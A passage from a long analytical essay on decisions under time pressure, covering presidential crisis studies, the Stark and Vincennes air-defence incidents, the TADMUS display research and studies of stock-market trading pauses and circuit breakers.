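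### Nineteen crises

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how American presidents made decisions in 19 crises between 1945 and 1975. They searched histories of each crisis for seven symptoms of poor procedure, such as considering too few options, ignoring the risks of the preferred option, making no plan in case it failed and filtering out unwelcome information. Outside experts rated each crisis's outcome. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict more. The correlation was a little above 0.6 on both measures, where 1 would be a perfect match.

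With only 19 cases, a correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Hindsight could also inflate the correlation, because historians who know that a crisis ended well may describe its meetings more kindly. A hard crisis could also produce both confused meetings and a bad result, much as hard chess positions produce both long thinking and poor moves.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, criticized the study using its best-documented case, the missile crisis, which Janis had long held up as a model of good procedure. Welch argued that new evidence showed the study's sources on the crisis were incomplete, which cast doubt on both its conclusions and its criteria for judging procedure. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989), in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, rejected this reassessment in the same issue of the journal.

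Changing the score of one case out of 19 would not by itself remove the correlation. Welch's objection matters more for the other 18, because if new evidence can change the picture of the most thoroughly studied crisis, the scores for less documented ones may be unreliable too. Random errors would make the link look weaker than it is, but a habit of overlooking the flaws in successful decisions would make it look stronger.

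Later work reached similar conclusions to the original study. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) re-examined the same 19 crises and identified five conditions that led to poor handling of information, including a lack of impartial leadership and of methodical procedures. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 newer cases from 1975 to 1993, using outcome ratings from 21 foreign policy experts. The situation a group faced had very little effect on the outcome or on how well the group handled information. The group's structure and its handling of information were both related to the outcome. Time pressure is only one part of a situation, so this is indirect evidence that procedure matters more than time pressure.

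The International Crisis Behavior project has coded hundreds of crises since 1918, but it has no comparison group without a deadline, because it counts a situation as a crisis only if leaders believe their time is limited. It does record how many days passed between the event that set off a crisis and a state's main response. A link between quick responses and war would still be hard to interpret, because a violent attack both calls for a quick response and makes war more likely.

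### Time or procedure

The White House tapes record one case in more detail than any of these datasets. Kennedy heard of the blockade option within hours of the first meeting, but his advisers needed five days to discover what was wrong with the air strike. That took photographs, sortie counts, legal opinions and memos that people had time to read and answer. Kennedy also helped by staying out of some of the discussions after announcing his own preference on the first day.

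In my view the procedure made the difference, but it needed more than a day. By contrast, in April 1961, nearly three months after taking office, Kennedy approved the landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, which failed within days. In the December interview he recalled that his advisers had been unanimous about the landing and had been wrong.

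## Air defence crews that fired too late and too soon

Kennedy had days to study an air strike, but the captain of a warship may have only minutes to decide whether to fire at an approaching aircraft. The crews of two American ships in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes. On 17 May 1987 the crew of the frigate Stark failed to stop two Iraqi missiles, which killed 37 sailors. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an airliner on a routine trip to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard.

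Iran and Iraq were at war, and both attacked merchant ships in the Gulf. The US Navy was there to protect shipping, and its crews worried much more about Iran than about Iraq.

### An hour's warning on the Stark

The Stark's crew knew about the Iraqi jet for about an hour, because an American radar plane was tracking it and other ships were relaying its position. At about 20:15 Captain Glenn Brindel visited the combat information centre, where the crew tracks contacts and controls weapons, and told the officer in charge to keep a close eye on the jet. This timeline combines an article from the U.S. Naval Institute with the findings of Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's official investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has released with parts blacked out.

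| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:58 | The ship's radar detects the jet about 70 miles away; Brindel goes to his cabin |
| 21:02 | The crew expect the jet to pass within 4 miles; its radar briefly locks on to the ship |
| 21:03 | A radar operator asks to radio a warning; the officer in charge answers, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The jet turns towards the ship, 32.5 miles away; nobody notices |
| 21:07 | The jet fires a missile; the officer notices the turn and sends for Brindel |
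| 21:08 | The jet fires again; the crew radio two warnings and arm the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit |

The crew had eleven minutes between radar contact and impact, and four minutes after the jet turned, but never fired a weapon or a decoy. Sharp found that the officer in charge had assumed the jet would fly past, and that the watch was preparing to collect data for the report they would have to file afterwards. A technician who operated the last-resort defensive gun had gone to the toilet. When an officer hurried to the weapons console, which had no operator, the ship's second-in-command was sitting there and had to get up.

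The crew had some reason to expect a harmless flight. According to the Naval Institute article, Iraq had flown about 330 such missions in nine months without hitting an American warship. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because by the test used earlier for missile alarms, 330 flights without an attack are consistent with a risk of up to 0.9 per cent per flight, and many of those flights probably never came near an American ship. Briefers had also told the Stark's officers that a deliberate attack was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

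Three days earlier the crew of the destroyer Coontz had handled a similar approach differently. When an Iraqi jet came within 39 miles, they asked it to identify itself, turned the ship to give its weapons a clear shot, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The jet never turned towards them. None of those steps would have harmed a friendly pilot, and the crew could have reversed them in minutes. At 21:03 the Stark's officer could have sent a radio message without yet deciding whether to shoot.

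### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated the second disaster. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and comments by General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe.

The Vincennes was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and when the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre. The ship was close to the centre of the airway, so the airliner flew almost straight at it on its normal route.

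The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers and displays. Its tapes recorded the airliner's range and altitude throughout the encounter.

| Minutes after take-off | Range (miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 4,000 | Radioed the first warnings |
| 3 | 34 | 6,160 | Identified the aircraft as an Iranian F-14 fighter |
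| 4 | 29 | 7,000 | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
| 5 | 20 | 10,000 | Held fire and kept warning |
| 6 | 16 | 11,230 | Began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 7 | 12 | 12,370 | Fired two missiles |

The missiles hit the aircraft at a range of 8 miles and an altitude of 13,500 feet. Fogarty calculated that Captain Will Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, because he was concentrating on the gunboats until the aircraft came within ten miles.

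Rogers had already held off firing once, when the airliner was 20 miles away, because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Waiting until it was 10 miles away gave him about another minute and a half. The extra time made the decision worse, because the only important new evidence he received was the false report that the plane was descending.

Crowe pointed out that the Aegis radar's long range normally gives a crew more time to gather data. Here the airport was only 47 miles away, so most of that advantage was lost. The computers' fast processing of the track could not extend the time the crew had to decide.

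### How a climbing airliner became a diving fighter

Aircraft carry a radio device, known as identification friend or foe, that answers coded queries from warships. Airliners reply in a mode that military aircraft also use, and the airliner did so throughout. But a petty officer on the Vincennes saw a reply in a purely military mode, with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

Fogarty traced the military reply to the way the equipment worked. After the petty officer selected the airliner on the screen, the separate device that read replies stayed pointed at the airport for about 90 seconds, because operators had to move it by hand. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, and the weather that day was carrying radio signals unusually far. The ship's main computer never recorded a military reply from the airliner. Even so, within a minute an operator had added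 an "F-14" label to the large screens the captain was watching.

Those screens could not show changes in altitude. To learn whether the aircraft was climbing, a crew member had to read a number on a small console display, remember it and compare it with a later one. The petty officer who relayed these figures to the command team reported a descent when the aircraft was about 15 miles away, and kept repeating it, eventually shouting. Three other crew members supported this, though Crowe doubted that they had reached the conclusion independently. The air-defence officer beside Rogers passed on the report without looking at the altitude on the console directly in front of him. This was the reverse of automation bias, because the console showed the correct altitude and nobody checked it.

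A Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist suggested that the petty officer's error was "scenario fulfilment", in which people who firmly expect an event may unconsciously reject data that contradict it and misread other data to fit. The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. Once the petty officer believed the aircraft was an F-14 that was ignoring warnings, he had reason to expect it to dive.

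Fogarty also considered simpler explanations. The petty officer may have read out only the range, which others took for altitude, or may have mixed up the two numbers. The range was falling, and "eleven, ten, nine" could easily sound like thousands of feet.

The crew may also have read another aircraft's speed as the airliner's. According to the ship's records, the computers changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 early in the flight. Two minutes before the ship fired, 4474 belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, and one operator called up that number for five seconds. The Vincennes later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was actually 383. The similar speeds may be a coincidence, but anyone who asked for the old number would have seen the other aircraft's data. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing a number at the same time, but this mistake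 could have happened without that.

Haste may have led the crew to misread the airliner as descending, but it can't explain why people still believed this hours later. More than nine hours after the shootdown, the ship's written report still said that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet. Fogarty found that it did pass through that altitude, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how Crowe gave a similar account in public. He said that the aircraft was diving outside the air corridor, but it was climbing inside it.

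Organisation also played a part, which is the focus of a 1992 thesis that The Black Vault has published. Rogers had moved the ship's best air-defence officer to a new seat, with a radio to run as well, and an inexperienced officer took over the old post. The petty officer thought the replacement was weak and began to act as leader, so the captain lost a second check on the reports.

### Would the right altitude have saved the airliner?

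Fogarty, Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if the computer system had been his only source of information. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any single report would have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack.

They may have started from different assumptions. In an invented example, a reported descent is ten times more likely if the aircraft is an attacker than if it is an airliner, and the reverse is true of a reported climb.

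| Chance of an attack before the altitude report | After "descending" | After "climbing" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 9% |
| 91% | 99% | 50% |

An undecided captain would almost certainly have held fire on hearing that the aircraft was climbing, but one who already believed it was an F-14 might have fired at even odds. The false F-14 label may therefore have mattered as much as the false altitude report, and it came three minutes earlier, when there was still time to question it.

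Most of the other evidence did little to show whether the aircraft was an airliner or a fighter. An airliner on that route would also have taken off from the airport that civilian and military aircraft shared, flown towards the ship and perhaps failed to answer its warnings. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to monitor the emergency frequency.

### How far the Stark changed the threshold

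After the Stark, the Navy revised its rules of engagement. Crowe wrote that the new rules clarified commanders' authority to protect their ships and stressed that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding. But the old rules already included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The change was mostly one of emphasis, though emphasis matters to a captain who knows what happened when the Stark waited. Fogarty listed the Stark among the factors on which Rogers based his decision.

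The frigate Sides, a third American ship, provides a rough comparison. It was about 18 miles from the Vincennes, operated under the same rules and tracked the same airliner, but it was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. Two of its crew took the aircraft for a civilian flight carrying pilgrims. The captain judged the aircraft harmless because its course would not bring it close to the Sides, it was emitting no fighter radar, an F-14 was poorly suited to attacking ships, and earlier flights had done no harm. His judgment shows that the new rules alone did not make captains want to shoot.

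In the month before the disaster, American ships in the area had challenged 150 contacts by radio without shooting down an airliner. Rogers let the aircraft come to about half the distance at which he had planned to fire. I think the memory of the Stark made holding fire feel more dangerous, but the false label and the gun battle explain more of the decision.

### TADMUS: testing displays and training

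The US Navy responded to both disasters with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), according to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris. Researchers gave experienced officers in a simulated combat information centre many ambiguous contacts to deal with in a short time.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that in 87 per cent of exchanges about what was going on, officers using their existing displays matched events to something they had seen before. In 12 per cent, they built a new story to explain the evidence. This supports Klein's account of experts who recognise a situation instead of comparing options.

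The officers also made mistakes like those on the Vincennes. They confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered descending aircraft as climbing or the reverse. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout the exercise, regardless of later information. Experts made these errors in a simulator, where no lives were at risk, so ordinary limits on memory, as well as fear, probably contributed to the mistakes on the Vincennes.

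The team then built a display to address those limits. One window plotted the aircraft's altitude and range over time, and an arrow beside the altitude figure showed whether it was rising or falling. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions it required. An officer who thought a contact was hostile would see "climbing" or "inside an airway" listed as evidence against that view. The software presented existing data and left the decision to the officers.

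Eight expert teams took part in the main test. Each ran two scenarios with its usual displays alone and two with the new display added, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. Observers who checked once a minute found the captain or the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons, using the new display 66 per cent of the time. With it, teams:

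- sent significantly fewer messages to clarify what was happening;
- identified significantly more of the critical contacts early;
- took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats.

These results suggest that software can save time and improve judgement, because officers who spend less time asking each other for altitudes have more time to think. But Morrison and colleagues could not separate the effects of the individual windows. The improvement might have come mostly from the list of conflicting evidence, the arrow, or just having another screen. The version they tested also differed somewhat from the later one, which dropped an unpopular window comparing each contact with a typical threat.

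None of the three measures counts shots at harmless aircraft. A crew that takes more defensive actions against real threats would have done better on the Stark, but whether it would also have avoided shooting down the airliner depends on how well it told threats from harmless aircraft. The finding about early identification is therefore the more encouraging one.

Researchers in the programme also tested training. Johnston, Paris and Smith write in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that earlier studies had shown that both the training and the display improved performance. All the training courses together would have taken about 12 and a half hours, so they cut them to five and a half. Trainees practised critical thinking on a computer, learned to spot good and bad teamwork, and then ran scenarios and reviewed their mistakes by replaying them on the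 new display.

The planned final experiment was to compare eight six-person teams that had both the training and the display with eight that had neither, on four 30-minute scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. The researchers also ran five teams with the display but without the training, to refine the method. By June 1999 four teams had taken part in the main comparison. The design could show whether the training and display worked together, but not how much the training added on its own, because no group received only the training.

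One training example shows why minutes are so scarce in the Gulf. Under the rules, a crew had to check that an aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, but a hostile aircraft could often fire before leaving. The trainers paused the replay at these moments so that teams could plan in advance how to respond.

### Ten seconds near Tehran

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

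Iran's civil aviation investigators, who published their final report in March 2021, described mistakes that began well before those ten seconds. The crew had moved the missile launcher and failed to realign its radar, so the airliner appeared on a bearing that was wrong by 107 degrees. The operator reported the target, got no reply and fired, although the procedure required approval first. The investigators concluded that the operator could have recognised an airliner despite the misalignment. The unit fired its second missile about 30 seconds after the first, so even by Hajizadeh's account it had time to reconsider before firing again.

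In June 2021, a forensic team set up by the Canadian government reported that it had found no evidence that Iran had planned to shoot down the airliner, but it called the Iranian account misleading. It blamed the operator and also senior civil and military officials, who had kept the airspace open to airliners while Iran's air defences were on high alert. Neither investigation was neutral, as Iran had reason to blame a single crew, and Canada had lost many citizens and had no access to the Iranian unit. But both found errors beyond the operator's rushed decision. Officials had hours to close the airspace, which would have removed nearly all the danger to passengers.

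### Where to set the threshold for firing

As with a doctor's cut-off, how certain a captain should be before firing depends on what a false alarm and a miss would each cost. Suppose that firing always stops a real attack and that holding fire always lets it succeed. If a miss kills M people and a false alarm kills F, firing saves lives on average only when the probability of an attack is greater than:

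F / (F + M)

The attack on the Stark killed 37 people, and shooting down a harmless Iraqi jet would have killed one pilot. On those numbers, firing would have made sense if the probability of an attack was above 1/38, or about 3 per cent. With 290 people on the airliner and the same 37 at risk on the ship, the threshold would rise to 89 per cent. If an attack would have killed 290 sailors, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

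The formula leaves out a captain's duty to the crew and the political damage from shooting down a friendly jet, which was a worry in 1987. It still shows why the lesson of the Stark, to fire sooner, was unsafe for a ship near a busy airport, where a false alarm would do hundreds of times more harm.

Fogarty's recommendations included giving crews the option of showing altitude on the large screens and rewording the radio warnings. Both changes would have improved the evidence crews had, without changing how much they needed before firing. The Vincennes had addressed its calls to an "unidentified aircraft" or an "Iranian fighter", which an airline pilot might reasonably have ignored. The new wording would include the aircraft's transponder code, so a pilot who was listening would know which aircraft the Navy meant and could answer within seconds.

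## Trading halts in stock markets

A stock exchange can stop trading in a share whose price is moving too fast, whereas the captain of the Vincennes could not stop the approaching aircraft while his crew checked its altitude. Tokyo's exchange halts trading in this way thousands of times a year and records every order to the millisecond. Stock markets therefore provide the best evidence on whether a forced delay, a rule that holds back an action for a set time, reduces mistakes.

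Traders can make the same two errors as a radar crew. They can sell in a panic over nothing (a false alarm) or keep their shares despite bad news that turns out to be real (a miss). Nobody can be sure at the time which choice is right, so researchers usually judge a price by where it settles later.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down about 4 per cent when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes, then recovered almost as fast. This became known as the flash crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American stocks and futures, published a joint report on it that September.

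According to the report, an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 14:32. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, so traders use it to bet on the market as a whole. The firm used a computer program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The program finished in about 20 minutes, while the firm had earlier taken more than five hours to complete a sale of that size.

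High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. In the 14 seconds from 14:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Their trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster because it sold in proportion to volume.

At 14:45:28 a safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

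Five seconds is too short for a person to judge what a headline means for the economy. If the pause helped, it did so by interrupting the cycle of selling and letting buyers, many of them computers, place new orders. Individual shares had no such pause. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 14:40 levels, some as low as a cent and others as high as $100,000.

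The contrast is some evidence that the pause helped, but this is one event, and the E-Mini may have been about to recover anyway. The causes of the crash are also disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing orders he meant to cancel.

*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) summarises several lessons the regulators drew. Heavy trading does not show that a market is liquid (that people can buy and sell without moving the price much). High-speed firms can remove liquidity very quickly, and trouble spreads between futures and shares. In June 2010 the SEC approved pauses for individual stocks.

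### How the rules work

A trading pause briefly stops trading in one share or contract when its price moves too far too fast. A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading across a whole stock market when an index falls by a set amount.

| Rule | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| American shares, from 2010 | Price more than 10% below the highest, or above the lowest, of the last five minutes | Five-minute pause |
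| American shares, from 2013 | Price more than 5% from the average of the last five minutes | Five-minute pause |
| Tokyo shares | Next trade would be roughly 1.5–3% from the last price | Pause until buyers and sellers meet within the limit, which widens every three minutes |
| Whole American market, from 2013 | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous close | 15-minute halt at 7% and at 13%; closed for the day at 20% |

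The table gives the usual version of the American rules for single shares, which have exceptions. For a share that peaked at $51 and averaged $50 over the last five minutes, trading would pause if the price fell below $45.90 under the 2010 rule, or below $47.50 under the later rule.

During these pauses the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers, but traders can still enter and cancel orders, so they can see how much others want to buy or sell, and at what price, before anyone is committed. In some older trading halts, by contrast, exchange staff decided when to stop trading, the halt could last for hours, and traders could not change their orders.

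Supporters say that a pause gives people time to take in news, find money to cover losses and place orders on whichever side, buying or selling, has too few. It also protects people who trade against the crowd. If someone offers to buy a falling share at $47, a better-informed seller may accept just before the price drops to $40. During a pause nobody can accept the offer, so the buyer can make it, watch what others do and withdraw it.

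Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, objected in 1989 that halts only postpone price swings. If the bad news is real, everyone who wanted to sell before the halt will still want to sell after it, and nobody can trade at the right price during the halt. The research is unsettled, and the two main studies of trading pauses cite the same 1988 article by Albert Kyle to support opposite sides of the debate.

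Lawrence Harris, another economist, took a position in between, arguing that a halt should help when uninformed traders have pushed the price away from its proper level and do harm when informed traders are moving the price towards that level. An exchange's computers cannot distinguish these cases, so any automatic rule will delay some price changes that ought to go ahead.

### Nasdaq before and after the rule

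After a trading pause, the paused shares are more volatile than others, meaning that their prices swing more. This is weak evidence about the effect of pausing, because exchanges only pause shares that were already volatile. The chess studies had the same problem, since players think longest about the hardest positions. To measure the effect of a pause, researchers need to know how volatile the same share would have been without one.

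*How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) compares trading pauses on Nasdaq with sharp price moves in the same shares before the pause rule existed. According to their 2017 working paper, Nasdaq had 1,513 pauses between June 2010 and June 2014, and they kept 195 that had enough trading before and after. The comparison group was 1,755 price moves of more than 5 per cent in five minutes between January 2009 and May 2010.

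They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of pause = (after − before, with pause) − (after − before, without pause)

Suppose volatility rises from 40 to 100 around a pause, and from 40 to 70 around a similar price move in 2009. The price move then accounts for 30 points of the 60-point rise around the pause, and the pause accounts for the other 30.

Hautsch and Horvath found that for about half an hour after a trading pause, volatility was about twice as high as it would have been without one. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, was about 20 per cent wider for the following hour, which made trading more expensive. Trading volume also doubled. They concluded that pauses do not calm markets.

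The pauses helped prices settle, but only after sharp rises. Without a pause, a share that had jumped kept climbing towards its eventual level for about four minutes. Two minutes after the jump, its eventual rise was 9 per cent larger than the rise so far. During a pause, the price implied by waiting orders reached that level within a minute. After sharp falls, prices reached a stable level almost at once with or without a pause, although regulators introduced the rule mainly because of a fall. The calculation leaves out 37 of the 195 pauses because no stable price emerged in the following hour.

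Markets changed between 2009 and 2014, which could account for some of the extra volatility, but Hautsch and Horvath found no significant differences in spreads, trading volume or volatility between the two periods. However, the 2010 rule paused trading after a price move of 10 per cent, while the comparison included earlier moves of 5 per cent or more. Some of the pauses therefore probably followed bigger shocks than the events they were matched with, and volatility is higher after bigger shocks.

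### Tokyo's accidental experiment

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, avoided comparing two periods by using an unusual feature of the Tokyo rules, which set the trigger in yen rather than as a percentage.

Suppose an exchange pauses trading in a share when orders would move its price by more than a set limit, which is 30 yen for shares priced between 1,000 and 1,500 yen and 40 yen for those between 1,500 and 2,000 yen. A share that closed at 1,480 yen will pause if the next morning's orders would move it by more than 2.0 per cent, while one that closed at 1,520 yen will pause only above 2.6 per cent. If overnight news takes 2.3 per cent off both, only the cheaper share pauses. The two companies may be equally sound, so chance largely decides which share pauses.

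Economists call a source of chance variation like this an instrument. The calculation, without its statistical adjustments, is:

effect of pause = change in the outcome ÷ change in the share of stocks that pause

In Kasahara and Yamada's data, moving the trigger one percentage point closer raised the chance of a pause by about 8.4 percentage points. Suppose it also lowered log volatility by 0.031, a figure chosen here to match their result. The roughly 8 in 100 shares that paused because of the closer trigger must account for the whole difference, so each pause lowered log volatility by 0.031 / 0.084 = 0.37, which is a fall in volatility of about 31 per cent.

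The data cover the 500 most valuable companies on the exchange from January 2014 to March 2021. The exchange paused these shares 77,528 times at the morning opening, on about 9 per cent of all the days and shares studied. Half of the pauses lasted three minutes or less. A plain comparison again made paused shares look more volatile afterwards, but with the instrument the result reversed:

- volatility was about 31 per cent lower in the first half hour of trading, and about 10 per cent lower in the half hour that began 90 minutes after the opening;
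- the bid-ask spread was narrower by about 0.08 per cent of the share price;
- prices were less accurate at nine o'clock, before the pause had done its work, but about as accurate as other shares' prices when trading began.

The benefits were smaller for shares that had fallen overnight or been very volatile the day before, and on days when the whole market had moved a lot. They were larger for less frequently traded shares. Pauses therefore seem to have helped least in the conditions most like a crisis. Sifat and Mohamad's *Ex-post effects of circuit breakers in crisis and calm markets* found a similar pattern in Malaysia, where shares could not move more than 30 per cent in a day. The upper limit calmed prices in quiet years, but the limits did poorly in the crises of 1997 and 2008, especially the lower one.

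The 31 per cent figure may be flawed because the half hour for each share begins when it starts trading, which is a few minutes later for a paused share. Prices are usually most erratic right after the opening, so a share that misses those minutes would look calmer even if the pause did nothing else. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because it was still there 90 minutes later. The study also appeared in a series published by the exchange's owner, which supplied the data, though both researchers work at universities.

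### Why the two studies disagree

| | Nasdaq | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Similar price moves before the rule existed | Shares under the same rule, closer to or further from the trigger |
| Size of move | 5–10% within minutes | 1.5–3% since the last price |
| Time of day | During trading | Morning opening |
| Length of pause | Five minutes | Until orders balance, often three minutes |
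| Number of pauses | 195 | 77,528 |

Hautsch and Horvath compare a market that has pauses with one that does not, so their result includes anything traders do because they expect a pause. Kasahara and Yamada study Tokyo, where every trader expects pauses and that expectation affects paused and unpaused shares alike. They can therefore measure how a pause affects a share, but not how the rule affects the market.

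Both results could be right if, for example, volatility were 50 in a market without the rule, 145 for a share that stops just short of a pause, and 100 for a share that pauses. Hautsch and Horvath would compare 100 with 50 and find that volatility doubled. Kasahara and Yamada would compare 100 with 145 and find that it fell by 31 per cent. But for this to explain the whole difference, the rule's existence alone would have to nearly triple volatility, which is hard to believe.

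Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from differences between the markets. In Tokyo, trading resumes as soon as buyers and sellers meet within the limit, and a larger imbalance leads to a longer pause. The American pause lasts five minutes even if the orders balance after one. The Tokyo result also applies only to shares whose pause depended on the exact distance to the trigger, so it covers pauses that follow a drop of 2 or 3 per cent but not pauses in a crash. Kasahara and Yamada write that neither study can separate the effect of its method from the effect of its market.

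The evidence for pausing trading is fairly strong for a rule like Tokyo's, applied to large companies after small shocks. The Nasdaq study covers conditions closer to a crisis, and its result is less favorable to pausing but rests on a weaker comparison.

### What traders do during the pause

On 13 March 2020, as the pandemic hit share prices, Toyota's shares were due to start trading in Tokyo at 9:00. They had closed at 6,309 yen the day before, but the orders waiting at 9:00 implied a price of 5,850 yen, a fall of more than 7 per cent. The exchange delayed the opening while new orders came in, and trading began at 9:09 at 5,926 yen, about a sixth of the way back to the previous close.

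Kasahara and Yamada found that, on average, 14 per cent of the initial move had reversed by the time trading began. They could see which orders caused the reversal. Some traders sent market orders, which go through at whatever price is available, and these mostly pushed the price further in the same direction. More traders sent limit orders, which name a price, and most of these went against the move. Many limit orders named a better price than the current one, which pulled the price back. New orders contributed more to the reversal than cancellations did.

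Hautsch and Horvath found much the same on Nasdaq. Sell orders built up after a price jumped, and buy orders after it dropped. Traders also seemed willing to trade at the prices they offered during a pause. They cancelled 30 to 50 per cent of these orders before the pause ended and about 70 per cent in total, compared with over 80 per cent of orders in normal trading.

Hautsch and Horvath explain the pattern with a model in which some traders know a share's real value and others overreact to news. If good news raises the value from 100 to 105 but the others think it is worth 107, the informed traders offer to sell at prices between 105 and 107, which pulls the price down towards 105. In ordinary trading they might hesitate because faster traders could accept their offers at the wrong moment, but a pause removes that risk. The model fits the data, but Hautsch and Horvath could not check whether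 the people placing these orders were better informed.

This resembles the earlier example of a president waiting for a second sensor. The pause improves the price by giving people with different information time to act on it, but more time adds little once they have acted. On Nasdaq, the price had settled within a minute, and Hautsch and Horvath suggest regulators could shorten the pause. In Tokyo, some traders held back their orders until just before they expected the opening, so part of the delay was wasted.

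The reversal in Tokyo was a little weaker after overnight falls (12 per cent) than after rises (16 per cent). Buyers in a falling market may fear that the price will drop further, and although a pause gives them time to come forward, it cannot make them willing to buy.

### The magnet effect

If traders expect a halt, they may rush to trade before it and so trigger it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled this possibility, known as the magnet effect, in 1994. Some traders have to sell, for example to pay out clients. They would normally spread their sales over time to avoid pushing the price down, but if a halt might block the later sales, they sell everything immediately.

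In a hypothetical example, an index is down 6.4 per cent, and trading halts if the loss reaches 7 per cent. A large fund needs to sell shares, and selling each half would lower the index by another half a percentage point. If the fund sells one half now and the other tomorrow, the index is down 6.9 per cent and trading continues. If the fund sells both halves now because it fears a halt would prevent it from selling later, the index is down 7.4 per cent and trading halts.

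Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), with a model of investors who trade to share risk. Investors cannot reduce their positions while trading is halted, so they want smaller ones as the index nears the trigger. In the model, a circuit breaker lowers share prices, makes them more volatile and raises the chance that the index hits the trigger.

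The evidence from real markets is mixed. Hautsch and Horvath found that on Nasdaq, volatility was higher in the half hour before a pause than in the earlier period, and spreads were about 10 per cent wider from some 45 minutes before the pause. Kasahara and Yamada found no sign of a magnet effect at the Tokyo opening, though they warn that traders may have more reason to rush during the day. Sifat and Mohamad list earlier studies on both sides, including conflicting findings for both Taiwan and China.

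Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 interruptions on two large European exchanges. Trading became slower and less aggressive as prices neared the trigger, and falling prices recovered slightly. This is fairly strong evidence that single shares do not show a magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt and push the price towards the trigger. Every case in the sample ended in an interruption, so prices might be expected to speed up beforehand even if traders ignored the trigger. The pattern was also the same whether or not the exchange published its triggers, although traders could only rush towards a trigger they knew.

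Traders may respond differently to a market-wide halt than to a halt in a single share, because when only one share is halted they can usually sell something similar. According to *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, traders held back just before the four market-wide halts in the United States in March 2020, and prices were steadier and more informative afterwards.

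The federation represents the exchanges that run circuit breakers, and its chief executive presented the results as proof that American rules are well designed. Its researchers compared conditions before and after each halt, but a frantic market often calms down even without one. They also found that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to trade after a market-wide halt than after a pause in one share. The study covers only four halts, all within two weeks, so its evidence is limited.

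### China's four days

China's share prices fell 45 per cent between June and August 2015, and regulators responded with a market-wide circuit breaker that took effect on 1 January 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5 per cent from its last close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent.

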